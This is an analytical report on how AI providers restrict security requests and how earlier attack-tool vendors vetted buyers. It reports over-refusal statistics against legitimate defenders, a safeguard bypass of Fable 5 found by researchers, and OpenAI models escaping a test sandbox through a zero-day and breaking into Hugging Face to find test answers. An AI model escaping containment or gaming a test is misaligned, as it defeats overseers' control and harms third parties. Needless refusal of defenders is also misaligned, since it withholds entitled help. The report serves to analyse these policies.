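A provider could reasonably explain how to make a program start automatically on a Windows computer but refuse to explain it for a particular Cisco network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both requests in the same class, but they carry different risks. Administrators often do this on Windows, it takes little skill, and antivirus software is likely to notice abuse. The Cisco request is unusual, the task needs an expert, and detection is weaker.

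The framework leaves the provider to decide how much risk to accept. It also rates one prompt at a time, so it can miss an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and say that providers need other controls that work across prompts.

### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. Its classifier blocks 950 of the malicious requests (95%) and misses 50. It also wrongly blocks 49,950 of the 999,000 legitimate requests (5%). About 1.9% of the 50,900 blocked requests are malicious.

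This happens even though the classifier is fairly accurate. The share of blocks that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *t* is the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks. When *p* is tiny, legitimate requests are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones.

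The provider can move the threshold, but catching more malicious requests means blocking more legitimate ones. The looser and stricter settings below are also invented.

| Setting | Malicious requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests missed | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 800 (80%) | 9,990 (1%) | 200 | 7.4% |
| Starting point | 950 (95%) | 49,950 (5%) | 50 | 1.9% |
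| Stricter | 990 (99%) | 149,850 (15%) | 10 | 0.7% |

Moving from the looser setting to the starting point stops 150 more malicious requests and blocks 39,960 more legitimate ones, or about 266 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Moving from there to the stricter setting stops only 40 more malicious requests and blocks 99,900 more legitimate ones, or about 2,500 for each. Interrupting 2,500 code reviews may be justified if it stops someone from getting a working exploit for unpatched hospital software, but even 266 interruptions are far too many if the malicious request would only have repeated what a free scanner reports. A threshold can therefore be justified even when few of the requests it blocks are malicious, but only if the harm it prevents is serious.

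It also follows that a provider shouldn't use one threshold for every kind of request. If half of all requests for ransomware came from criminals, 95% of the requests the same classifier blocked would be criminal. This is a good reason to be strict in Anthropic's prohibited category, where few users are legitimate. The safety margin is hardest to justify for low-risk work, where nearly all users are legitimate.

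The chance of a classifier error also grows when people send many requests. If errors were independent, a tester who sent 50 requests in a day would have a 92% chance of at least one wrongful block, and an agent working unattended might stop there. An attacker who reworded a request 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one version through. These figures are rough because real errors cluster around certain topics and wordings, but they suggest that a classifier will be more useful against attackers if the provider also detects accounts that keep trying.

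Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 falls back to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. That figure includes blocks for biology and chemistry, and it covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security. The rate for a security team could be many times higher. But getting an answer from a weaker model harms a customer less than getting no answer. A provider that chooses a wide safety margin ought to publish how often it blocks security customers in error, since nobody else has the data to work it out.

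### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, an outside study by Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), measured how often models refuse defenders. It used 2,390 legitimate prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (tightening a machine's settings against attack), but none for reading logs.

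The models refused students more often when they said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, against 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention of authorisation from the refused prompts and tried again, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. These models are now old, so the study is best read as a record of how earlier models handled the problem.

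Saebo and colleagues tested much newer models in November 2026. They made three requests about each of 430 known vulnerabilities: find and explain the flaw, build a proof of concept, and build a full exploit. Three security experts rated every proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that needed less work to turn into a weapon. The researchers counted all explanations as safe, along with proofs of concept rated 1 or 2. They counted proofs of concept rated 3 or 4 and all full exploits as risky.

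Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones because they turned down all proofs of concept, including the 157 with low ratings. GPT-6 Astra explained flaws in all but five cases and refused everything else. Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.6% of the safe requests, so it refused about half of those that asked it only to find and explain a flaw. A wide safety margin would produce this result, although Anthropic published its four categories for a different model.

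The study offers some evidence that providers could allow more security requests. It gave two open-weight models a working proof of concept and asked them to develop it into an exploit. With proofs rated 4, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27. With proofs rated 3, the other's rose from 11 to 18 out of 24. The study found no comparable help from lower-rated proofs. A provider that allowed these lower-rated proofs would give testers much of what they need to get a flaw fixed, at little added risk.

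Sorting the proofs reliably would be difficult, though, because two experts rating the same proof put it on the same side of the safety line only 82% of the time. A classifier trained on such labels will reproduce the disagreement, and a cautious provider will be tempted to block the whole group.

Explaining the purpose of a request doesn't reliably help a model separate safe requests from risky ones. When Saebo and colleagues added a plausible context, such as a penetration test for a client, Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered more risky ones. Three other models barely changed. An honest explanation can therefore make one provider's model more likely to refuse a defender, while a false one can make another provider's model more likely to help an attacker.

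The study treats every request for a full exploit as one that a safe model should refuse. Penetration testers would disagree, so the study probably understates how much refusals hinder their work.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in part of its production systems. The intruder was an AI agent acting without human direction. It was active for about four days, according to a summary by Rob T. Lee of the security training body SANS, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident.

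After a security incident, Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and wanted AI models to help reconstruct what had happened. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that responders first sent the material to frontier models on commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face didn't name the providers.

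The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, so no credentials left the company. They used it to trace the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours rather than the usual days.

Anthropic classes log analysis and incident response as benign, so blocking them would count as an error. The error is hard to avoid if, as *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out, a filter examines only the submitted material and can't consider the sender's role. But the provider can also examine the answer the customer will receive. An explanation of a past attack helps a criminal much less than a new exploit does, even if both conversations are full of attack code. Classifiers that judge the answer should be able to use that difference.

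In its disclosure, Hugging Face doesn't estimate how much time it lost to the refusals. The company also had unusual advantages, since it employs people who know open models well and owns the infrastructure to run them. Lee advises security teams to test a capable open-weight model before they need one. That is good advice for a large company, but a small hospital under attack will probably depend on whatever help its hosted model provides.

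On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their offensive abilities with refusals reduced and production classifiers switched off. The models escaped from the test environment through a zero-day and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. After retrospective testing, OpenAI said it believed that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. The company has an interest in believing this, but the claim is plausible because those safeguards exist to stop this kind of activity.

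The case supports both sides, because safeguards on hosted models hindered the victim and the attack came from models without safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that the disclosures don't show that ordinary hosted access caused the intrusion, or that publishing the models' weights would have prevented it. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

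OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but too late to help in the emergency. A provider that reserves help for approved customers should either let incident responders get approval within hours or exempt the analysis of captured attacks from the restriction.

### Whether other models make blocking pointless

Before OpenAI's disclosure, David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, responded to the refusals by arguing that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway only makes America less competitive (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them.

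The argument has force because a block prevents no harm if an attacker can get identical help elsewhere, yet it still hinders defenders. In the illustrative example, the 950 correct blocks would then prevent no harm to offset the 49,950 wrongful ones. Saebo and colleagues found that three open-weight models each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests and succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. Britain's NCSC also named cheap open models as one source of AI for this autumn's attackers.

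Anthropic thinks it is beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix vulnerabilities that many widely available models can also find. It wants to block only the discoveries that other models can't make. This is a good principle because it limits the drawbacks of blocking to cases where a block might change what an attacker can do.

Anthropic did not stick to it under pressure. In June, researchers at Amazon found a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Using it, they got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic described this as routine defensive work. But the US government had restricted the model after learning of the researchers'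 report, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so it makes defenders' work harder while, on Anthropic's own evidence, taking almost nothing away from attackers.

Sacks's argument fails where the other models are not as good. Saebo and colleagues used known vulnerabilities and supplied a description of each one when they asked for an exploit, so their results are weak evidence about finding new flaws in well-protected systems. A single generation of models can make a large difference in that work. The security lab Irregular tested models on finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to OpenAI's system card. If an attacker's best open model performs like last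 year's frontier model, a provider that blocks access to this year's model denies the attacker a more capable tool. The trade in resold accounts also suggests that some attackers still prefer hosted models, if only for convenience.

If defenders have little use for a kind of help, its availability elsewhere is a weaker reason to provide it. Criminals can probably get ransomware from an open model, but a provider that refuses to write it inconveniences very few honest customers, so even a small chance of stopping an attack justifies the refusal.

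Anthropic's rule makes its comparison with what other models *can* do, but a rival's hosted model is no use to an attacker if it refuses to look for a flaw it could find. It would be fairer to compare with models that will answer the request, which are mostly open-weight. Otherwise, two providers could each relax their safeguards by pointing to the other's capabilities.

The provider also cannot easily know in advance whether a search will find an exceptional flaw. A request to check code for flaws reads the same whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a top expert would spot. The provider can guess from the target and the depth of the search, or it can wait for the result and withhold it. Withholding the result would leave the code's owner exposed to a flaw that the provider's own system had just found. The provider should therefore reserve the finding instead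 of discarding it, and release it once the customer has shown that the code is theirs or has reported the flaw to whoever maintains it.

Finally, the comparison changes with every new release. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021. A model that could have found it that month would have helped attackers a great deal, but today every scanner detects it. To follow its rule, Anthropic would have to keep testing its blocks against the newest open models and lift any block that no longer makes a difference.

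## How makers of penetration-testing tools have controlled their customers

Software companies sold attack tools to defenders long before AI models could write exploits. Red teams need software that behaves like the tools criminals use. Some makers check every buyer, while others give their tools to anyone. Criminals got the tools either way, after delays ranging from days to years.

### Cobalt Strike

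The best-documented case is Cobalt Strike. The tool dates from 2012, and the security company Fortra bought it in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. It is a post-exploitation tool, which means it is used after an attacker has found a way into a network. The user installs a small program called a Beacon on a compromised computer. The Beacon reports to the user's control server and lets the user examine the machine, copy files and install more software. Red teams use it to show clients how far an intruder could get after an employee opens a malicious attachment, and ransomware gangs use it in the same way before demanding money.

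Fortra vets buyers of Cobalt Strike and requires them to comply with usage restrictions and export controls. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) calls the vetting "stringent" but gives no details. A commentator quoted in Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) criticised the previous owner for restricting purchases by cybersecurity vendors. Such a restriction keeps a tool useful to red teams, because vendors would study the tool to block it. But the restriction also hinders the companies that protect victims and does nothing to stop piracy.

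Piracy was the main problem. Criminals obtained older versions and "cracked" them to run without a valid licence. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) says that criminals have downloaded unlicensed copies from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s, and that the tool became their "go-to" for network intrusion. Legal copies come with training guides and videos, so a beginner needs little skill or money. Gallagher's *The Phantom Menace*, an analysis for the security company Sophos, reports that by 2023 so many leaked versions were free that only inexperienced criminals were likely to pay for one.

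Microsoft saw ransomware operators use cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to deploy Conti and LockBit ransomware. It also says that attackers used such copies against the government of Costa Rica and Ireland's Health Service Executive. Microsoft linked ransomware families associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries, though Cobalt Strike may not have played a part in every attack. It also estimated that hackers had used cracked copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years.

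### The court order and Operation Morpheus

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York gave Microsoft, Fortra and the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Health-ISAC), through which healthcare organisations exchange warnings, permission to disrupt the criminals' servers. The complaint tied the sixteen unnamed defendants to the Conti, LockBit and BlackCat ransomware gangs and the Evil Corp crime group, according to Hackread's *Microsoft and Fortra to Take Down Malicious Cobalt Strike Infrastructure*. The companies' claims included copyright infringement, because the criminals had altered Fortra's and Microsoft's code. That argument would have been harder to make against a gang that had bought a genuine licence through a front company.

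The order let Microsoft take over internet addresses and domains that the control servers used, as Health-ISAC's Errol Weiss explains in the group's *Microsoft teams up to take legal action against cybercriminals*. A Beacon that can't reach its server is no longer under the criminal's control. The companies could also ask hosting firms and national response teams to take servers offline. The companies expected the gangs to move elsewhere and planned to seek a permanent injunction, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft, Fortra get court order to disrupt Cobalt Strike* (2023). Christopher Glyer, a Microsoft researcher, thought this continuing authority was the important part of the order. Weiss expected the disruption to strain the criminals' resources without stopping them.

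Police followed with Operation Morpheus in the last week of June 2024. The NCA led it, with Europol, the FBI and forces from five other countries. They acted against 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of these (86%) were offline by the end of the week. Police took down some servers themselves and sent hosting companies abuse notices about others, but the NCA announced no arrests. Police had prepared for more than two and a half years, during which they and companies shared almost 1.2 million indicators of compromise.

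In March 2025 Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years and that the partners had seized more than 200 domains. The average time from detecting a copy to taking it down was now under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Fortra credits automated identification and takedown notices for the faster removals. It doesn't explain how it counted the copies, and it has an obvious interest in the result.

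The nearest outside check comes from Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company that scans the internet for attackers' control servers. Its *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) attributes two-thirds of the offensive-tool servers the company found in 2024 to Cobalt Strike. Its *2025 Year in Review* puts Cobalt Strike at about half of detections in 2025, still easily the most common such tool.

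These shares are hard to reconcile with an 80% fall. If the number of other tools' servers had stayed constant, Cobalt Strike would have needed a share of about 83% before the fall to end up with half. If the other tools had grown, as several did, its starting share would have needed to be even higher. Cobalt Strike dominated the company's findings in 2022, but its lead was much narrower in 2020, when Recorded Future counted 1,441 Cobalt Strike servers and 1,122 for its rival Metasploit, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*.

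The two companies may be counting different things. Fortra counts unauthorised copies, while scans can also pick up servers that licensed testers run. Recorded Future warns that it keeps adding detections, which makes comparisons between years imperfect. Counts of addresses can also mislead. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* traces a sudden surge in servers in December 2025 to what looked like a couple of instances spread over hundreds of addresses. The crackdown probably reduced criminal use by a lot, but the 80% figure is Fortra's own. Some attackers also seem to have switched tools, since Recorded Future saw RedGuard, Ligolo and Supershell spread during 2025.

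### Metasploit, free to everyone

HD Moore started Metasploit. Its makers cannot vet its users because the tool is open source, so anyone can download it, read the code and change it. It also covers more of an attack than Cobalt Strike, because it can exploit a vulnerability to get into a machine and then control the machine through an agent called Meterpreter.

Gallagher found that Sophos products detected Metasploit's Meterpreter far more often than Cobalt Strike in the six months to spring 2023. This suggests that free release leads to heavy criminal use, but the comparison probably overstates the difference slightly, because security products count only what they recognise and their makers have had years to study Metasploit's code.

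Some skilled attackers choose Metasploit because it is so common. Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer said in The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) that a hacking group called Turla used it for the first stage of intrusions. If an attempt failed, the victim found only traces of a tool that anybody might have used. Defenders can also benefit from open code. Litvak built detection rules from the code of published tools, which attackers find harder to disguise than the text inside a program.

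### Brute Ratel, vetted and then cracked

Chetan Nayak, who had worked on red teams at CrowdStrike and Mandiant, released Brute Ratel in December 2020. It is similar to Cobalt Strike but puts more emphasis on avoiding detection. By May 2022 it had 480 users at 350 customers, at $2,500 per user for the first year, according to *When Pentest Tools Go Brutal* by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. That same month someone submitted a malicious file containing Brute Ratel to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, and none of the 56 products flagged it.

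Nayak checked buyers and could revoke the licence of any who turned out to be criminals, according to SANS. Attackers still obtained licences. Nayak said that the attackers in one campaign had a licence leaked by an aggrieved employee, according to SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers*. Vitali Kremez, chief executive of the intelligence firm AdvIntel, said that former Conti members had set up sham American companies to buy licences. Checking that a company exists will not catch one that criminals have registered for this purpose.

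Nayak lost the power to revoke access to Brute Ratel in September 2022. Someone uploaded a complete copy of version 1.2.2 to VirusTotal, and a Russian-speaking group called Molecules reportedly produced a cracked version that ran without an activation key. Posts about the crack soon appeared on at least five crime forums, according to BushidoToken's *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* (2022). Nayak blamed the testing firm MDSec for the leak. BushidoToken says that accusation has been disproven and nobody knows who uploaded the file.

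Brute Ratel did not replace Cobalt Strike, although many people expected it to. Gallagher found fewer than 20 distinct detections among Sophos customers between September 2022 and March 2023, compared with thousands for Cobalt Strike. One likely reason is that the leak also gave security companies a copy, which they quickly learned to detect. Nayak's later protections may also have kept newer versions out of circulation. Or criminals may have had little reason to switch, since they already had Cobalt Strike for free and some disliked Brute Ratel's interface. Attackers may have avoided networks that Sophos protected, which would make the count too low.

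Recorded Future reported a significant rise in Brute Ratel detections in 2024. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes an intruder who kept access to one network for nearly two months with the help of Brute Ratel and Cobalt Strike.

### The Shellter leak

Shellter disguises other programs so that antivirus software lets them run. Red teams use it to avoid rewriting their own tools each time a security company learns to detect them. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER*, the Shellter Project, which makes the tool, limits sales by country, vets the organisations that apply and binds them with a licence agreement. The company said that this vetting had prevented misuse since February 2023.

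Shellter released version 11.0 of Shellter Elite on 16 April 2025, and by the end of the month criminals were using it to spread infostealers, programs that steal passwords and other data. A seller offered a copy on a crime forum in mid-May. Elastic's researchers found the same licence expiry time, down to the millisecond, in every sample they listed, and suggested that all the criminals were using one leaked copy. Shellter confirmed that a company that had recently bought licences had leaked its copy.

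The two companies then argued about who should have told whom. Shellter called Elastic "reckless and unprofessional" for publishing without warning it first. Shellter identified the customer only after Elastic published the research and supplied samples, according to SecurityWeek's *Legitimate Shellter Pen-Testing Tool Used in Malware Attacks*. Shellter had been about to send that customer a new version that was better at avoiding detection, including by Elastic's product, but had postponed the launch for unrelated personal reasons.

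Shellter also alleged that Elastic had known for several months. Elastic replied that it first noticed suspicious activity on 18 June and published within two weeks of establishing that Shellter was involved. Elastic argued that prompt publication helps defenders most. The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Leaked Shellter Tool* (2025) includes both statements and a later one in which Shellter said it did not object to the publication itself and only wanted to be told sooner.

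Shellter seems right on that narrower point. Elastic owed its first duty to the people whose passwords criminals were stealing, and waiting for a vendor's permission would have been wrong. But it could have sent Shellter a sample as soon as it recognised the product, without delaying publication, and Shellter could then have cut off the customer earlier. Elastic might reasonably have worried that a vendor whose business is evading security products would use the warning to evade them better. However, Shellter could have used the licence data in a sample to work out which customer to investigate, and the sample would not have revealed how Elastic detected it.

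The licence expiry date that revealed the leak, 17 April 2026, was also a safeguard, because Shellter's licensed features stop working once it passes. A built-in expiry works even if nobody notices the theft, although a capable criminal may be able to remove it. Shellter said it would strengthen its protections against copying.

### The argument over publishing attack tools

Security researchers have argued for years about whether anyone should release penetration-testing tools without restriction. Andrew Thompson of Mandiant became the best-known critic. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a reply, quotes him as writing in 2019 that putting them on the open internet had "no viable justification". Thompson accepted that the tools help security but objected to giving them to everyone. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, summarises the critics' argument that free tools save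 attackers from having to write their own. The tools are also deniable and easy to discard after use, according to scriptjunkie's outline of the debate, *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019).

Supporters of publication answer that defenders often don't take a weakness seriously until a red team exploits it. In a reply to the critics that appears in Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, Amit Serper added that attackers without a public tool would build an unknown one, which would be harder to detect. Another benefit, according to scriptjunkie, is that people without money or connections can learn the trade from free code and show employers what they can do.

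Much of the disagreement is about what attackers would do without the published tools, which varies by attacker. An intelligence agency can write its own. Litvak told The Daily Swig that criminal groups have fewer resources and use public tools to save effort. Free release therefore probably helps weaker attackers most. It also helps defenders who could never afford $2,500 a year for each tester, so knowing who benefits isn't enough to decide whether the tools should be freely released.

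Litvak's 2020 study is the most careful attempt to measure attackers' use of public code. He compared the code of 80 open-source projects with a database of thousands of malware samples that researchers had attributed to particular groups, and added 29 script-based tools from published reports. Attackers of every skill level reused public code. They most often took remote-control tools and libraries that hide a program in another program's memory. The least skilled copied code they barely understood and left incriminating traces in it.

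The study shows that reuse is widespread, but it can't show how many attacks would have failed without the tools. Recorded Future's server counts have the same limitation. Litvak doubted the value of publishing complete attack frameworks but acknowledged that nobody had hard data on the benefits.

Thompson proposes limited release as the alternative to open release, but limited releases leak. Brute Ratel was publicly cracked about 21 months after launch, although criminals had licences before that, and criminals had the leaked version of Shellter Elite within about two weeks of its release. Restriction mainly delays misuse, which is valuable if defenders use the time to prepare. That is hard when the maker won't sell to the companies that build defences.

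### How a hosted model differs

A software vendor hands over a copy of its product, so one dishonest or careless customer can release it to everyone. With a hosted model, someone who gets through the vetting or steals a customer's credentials gets only an account, which the provider can close. Fortra needed a court order and the help of police in several countries to take unauthorised copies offline, and it is still sending notices. If thieves copied the model's weights, though, the provider would have the same problem as Fortra, and the stolen copies would not even have a licence check.

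The provider can also search its own logs. Shellter needed another company's samples to identify the customer that had leaked its product. A provider that receives a credible report of misuse can find the account within hours, unless it has agreed to keep no records for that customer. It therefore has less excuse than Shellter had for not knowing. It also has more reason to give outside researchers a quick way to contact it.

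This visibility puts honest customers' data at risk. A tester who runs Cobalt Strike on a private server doesn't have to show Fortra the client's data, but one who uses a hosted model may send the provider a map of the client's network, working passwords and a list of unfixed flaws. Anyone who broke into the provider's logs, or misused a job there, could use this information to attack many companies at once. A provider that keeps such records to catch criminals should delete them on a fixed schedule and limit which employees can read them.

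An AI provider also operates at a larger scale. Nayak had 350 customers, few enough for a small business to know individually, and criminals still got through the checks. Suppose that one customer in 350 is a front for criminals. A provider that opened a restricted tier to 100,000 organisations, with checks of the same quality, would admit about 286 fronts. A single one could make a vendor of downloadable software lose control of its product permanently. An AI provider can recover from each one, but only if it keeps monitoring customers after approving them.

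## How exploit brokers and spyware companies have chosen their buyers

Unlike penetration testers, governments that buy exploits and spyware usually don't have the target's permission, and their operations depend on the target not noticing. Companies in this trade have long said they choose their buyers carefully. Leaks, a lawsuit and a theft have since shown how accurate those claims were.

### The market for zero-days

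Independent researchers and specialist companies find zero-days and write exploits for them. Some sell to brokers, such as Crowdfense in the United Arab Emirates or Operation Zero in Russia, which resell to government agencies. Other researchers work at contractors such as Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris. Spyware companies buy or write exploits and package them so that a police officer can use them without knowing how they work.

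The highest prices are for exploit chains, which use several exploits in sequence to defeat a device's protections, ideally without the owner clicking on anything. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) lists Crowdfense's offers from 2024. *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023) reports that Operation Zero offered far more in 2023 and said its end user was a country outside NATO. The other prices below come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which warns that a broker's price list is only an offer.

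| Company | Product | Price | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Zero | iPhone or Android exploit | Up to $20 million | Published offer |
| Crowdfense | iPhone exploit | $5 million to $7 million | Published offer |
| Crowdfense | Exploit for the Chrome browser | Up to $3 million | Published offer |
| Zerodium | Android exploit | Up to $2.5 million | Published offer |
| Azimuth Security | Access to the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone | $900,000 | Press report with named sources |
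| Seller on a crime forum | Exploit for Fortinet firewalls | $30,000 | Asking price |

A broker may advertise a price that it never pays, but published offers can also be too low. Operation Zero's chief executive told TechCrunch that his competitors probably offer more than their public lists show, as SecurityWeek reported. Crowdfense offers much less for flaws in edge devices, the firewalls and gateways at the border of a company's network, according to TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*.

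Much of an exploit's price depends on secrecy. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw and issues a fix, the exploit stops working on every updated device. Buyers therefore pay for exclusive use, and Pesoli and colleagues stress that the million-dollar offers are for working, exclusive access rather than for a bug alone. Secrecy also makes the trade awkward because, as d'Antoine (2026) points out in *Introducing the Half-Day*, a customer can't inspect an exploit before buying it.

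Software makers also buy information about flaws, but they do it to fix them. Google's bounty programme paid out a record total of more than $17 million in 2025, which would buy about three iPhone exploits at Crowdfense's prices.

### How long a zero-day stays secret

The best-known estimates of how long zero-day exploits last come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The study uses data from a group of vulnerability researchers on more than 200 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after the flaw's discovery. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted longer than nine and a half years.

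They also measured how often other people found and disclosed the same flaw. After one year, outsiders had disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile, so a holder of 20 zero-days would lose roughly one a year. The median share was below 1% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. Exploits that the group had bought from third parties lasted only 1.4 years on average, which may be the more relevant figure for a broker's customers.

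After finding an exploitable flaw, the researchers needed a median of 22 days to write a working exploit. Ablon and Bogart concluded that scarcity contributes more to the price than labour does.

People in the trade disputed the long lifetimes at the time. Logan Brown, whose company Exodus sells exploits, put the average shelf life at about one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* says the dataset was small and possibly unusual. It also notes that the study counted public disclosures, while critics of government stockpiles worry more about a rival agency finding the same flaw and keeping it secret.

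AI has weakened the main reason for expecting private exploit hunters and public researchers to find few of the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggested that the two groups were looking for different flaws with different techniques. If both now use the same few models, they are more likely to find the same flaws.

This is already happening in open-source software. Willy Tarreau, who handles reports to the Linux kernel's security list, said this spring that the list was getting duplicate bug reports from different people every day, which had never happened before (quoted in Willison 2026). The kernel's documentation now warns that several researchers often find the same AI-discovered bug on the same day, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. One contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) was tempted to assume that any flaw an AI model had found would be easy for others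 to find, and to stop keeping such reports secret while a fix was prepared.

Cheap models can repeat much of this work. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, took 95 real vulnerabilities that their company's AI system had discovered and asked ten inexpensive models to find them again. The best model found 65 in four attempts. But the researchers had told the models which files to examine, and finding the right file in a large program is a big part of the job. There were also some flaws that none of the models found, mostly in code written in C, the language of much basic internet software.

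Old flaws are also being disclosed faster. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 newly published vulnerability records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Among bugs whose code they could date, monthly counts of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as high from July to October as in 2025. RAND's long average depended on flaws like these staying hidden. Few records name the tool that found the bug, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI.

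RAND's figures probably now greatly overstate how well flaws in popular open-source software stay secret. The evidence is much weaker for closed systems such as phones. The recent studies count only reported flaws, so they can't show how many exploits remain unused in private collections. Turning a flaw into a reliable phone exploit also takes much more work than finding it. D'Antoine, who works for a New York security firm, calls an undisclosed exploit for heavily scanned software a "half-day". It still works and sells, but the buyer should expect it to stop working early.

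### Hacking Team's promises and its customer list

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold spyware called Remote Control System to governments. In its published policy, the company said it sold only to government agencies and refused to sell to countries blacklisted by the UN, the EU, NATO or the United States. An outside panel reviewed proposed sales. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's emails and files, so anyone could check whether it had followed its policy.

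The files listed customers in Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Uzbekistan, as well as the FBI. The company had told UN investigators that it had no current business in Sudan, where the UN had imposed an arms embargo over Darfur. The leak contained a 2012 invoice for €480,000 to Sudan's intelligence service. An internal list marked Sudan as "not officially supported".

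Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in 2014 and again in 2015 finding Hacking Team's spyware in attacks on Ethiopian journalists living abroad. The company suspended its Ethiopian customer and then, according to the leaked emails, discussed a new contract with it. An outside panel is of little use if the company can keep a customer despite such evidence.

The leak also exposed a weakness further up the supply chain. Netragard, an American company that bought and resold exploits, had sold one to Hacking Team without knowing who Hacking Team's customers were. Netragard closed its exploit business within two weeks of the leak, saying that it could not adequately vet the ethics and intentions of new buyers.

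Within days of the leak, criminals were also using an Adobe Flash zero-day they had found in Hacking Team's files. A seller that can't secure the dangerous capabilities it collects puts the public at risk, however well it chooses its buyers.

### NSO Group and WhatsApp's lawsuit

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without any action by its owner. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, NSO maintains that it sells only to vetted law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The company adopted a human-rights policy in 2019. In a June 2021 transparency report, it said it had 60 customers in 40 countries and had turned down more than $300 million in sales after human-rights reviews. It also said it had cut off five customers since 2016, at a cost of more than $100 million.

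Less than three weeks later, a group of news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation based on a leaked list of phone numbers. Amnesty International's technical laboratory examined 67 phones from the list and found signs of Pegasus on 37. The people on the list included journalists and human-rights activists. NSO denied that it was a list of its customers' targets.

NSO's reviews may well have kept Pegasus from some bad buyers. But NSO mainly assessed customers before the sale, and afterwards it relied on outside complaints and on logs that the customer had to hand over. The people with the most reason to complain usually didn't know their phones were infected.

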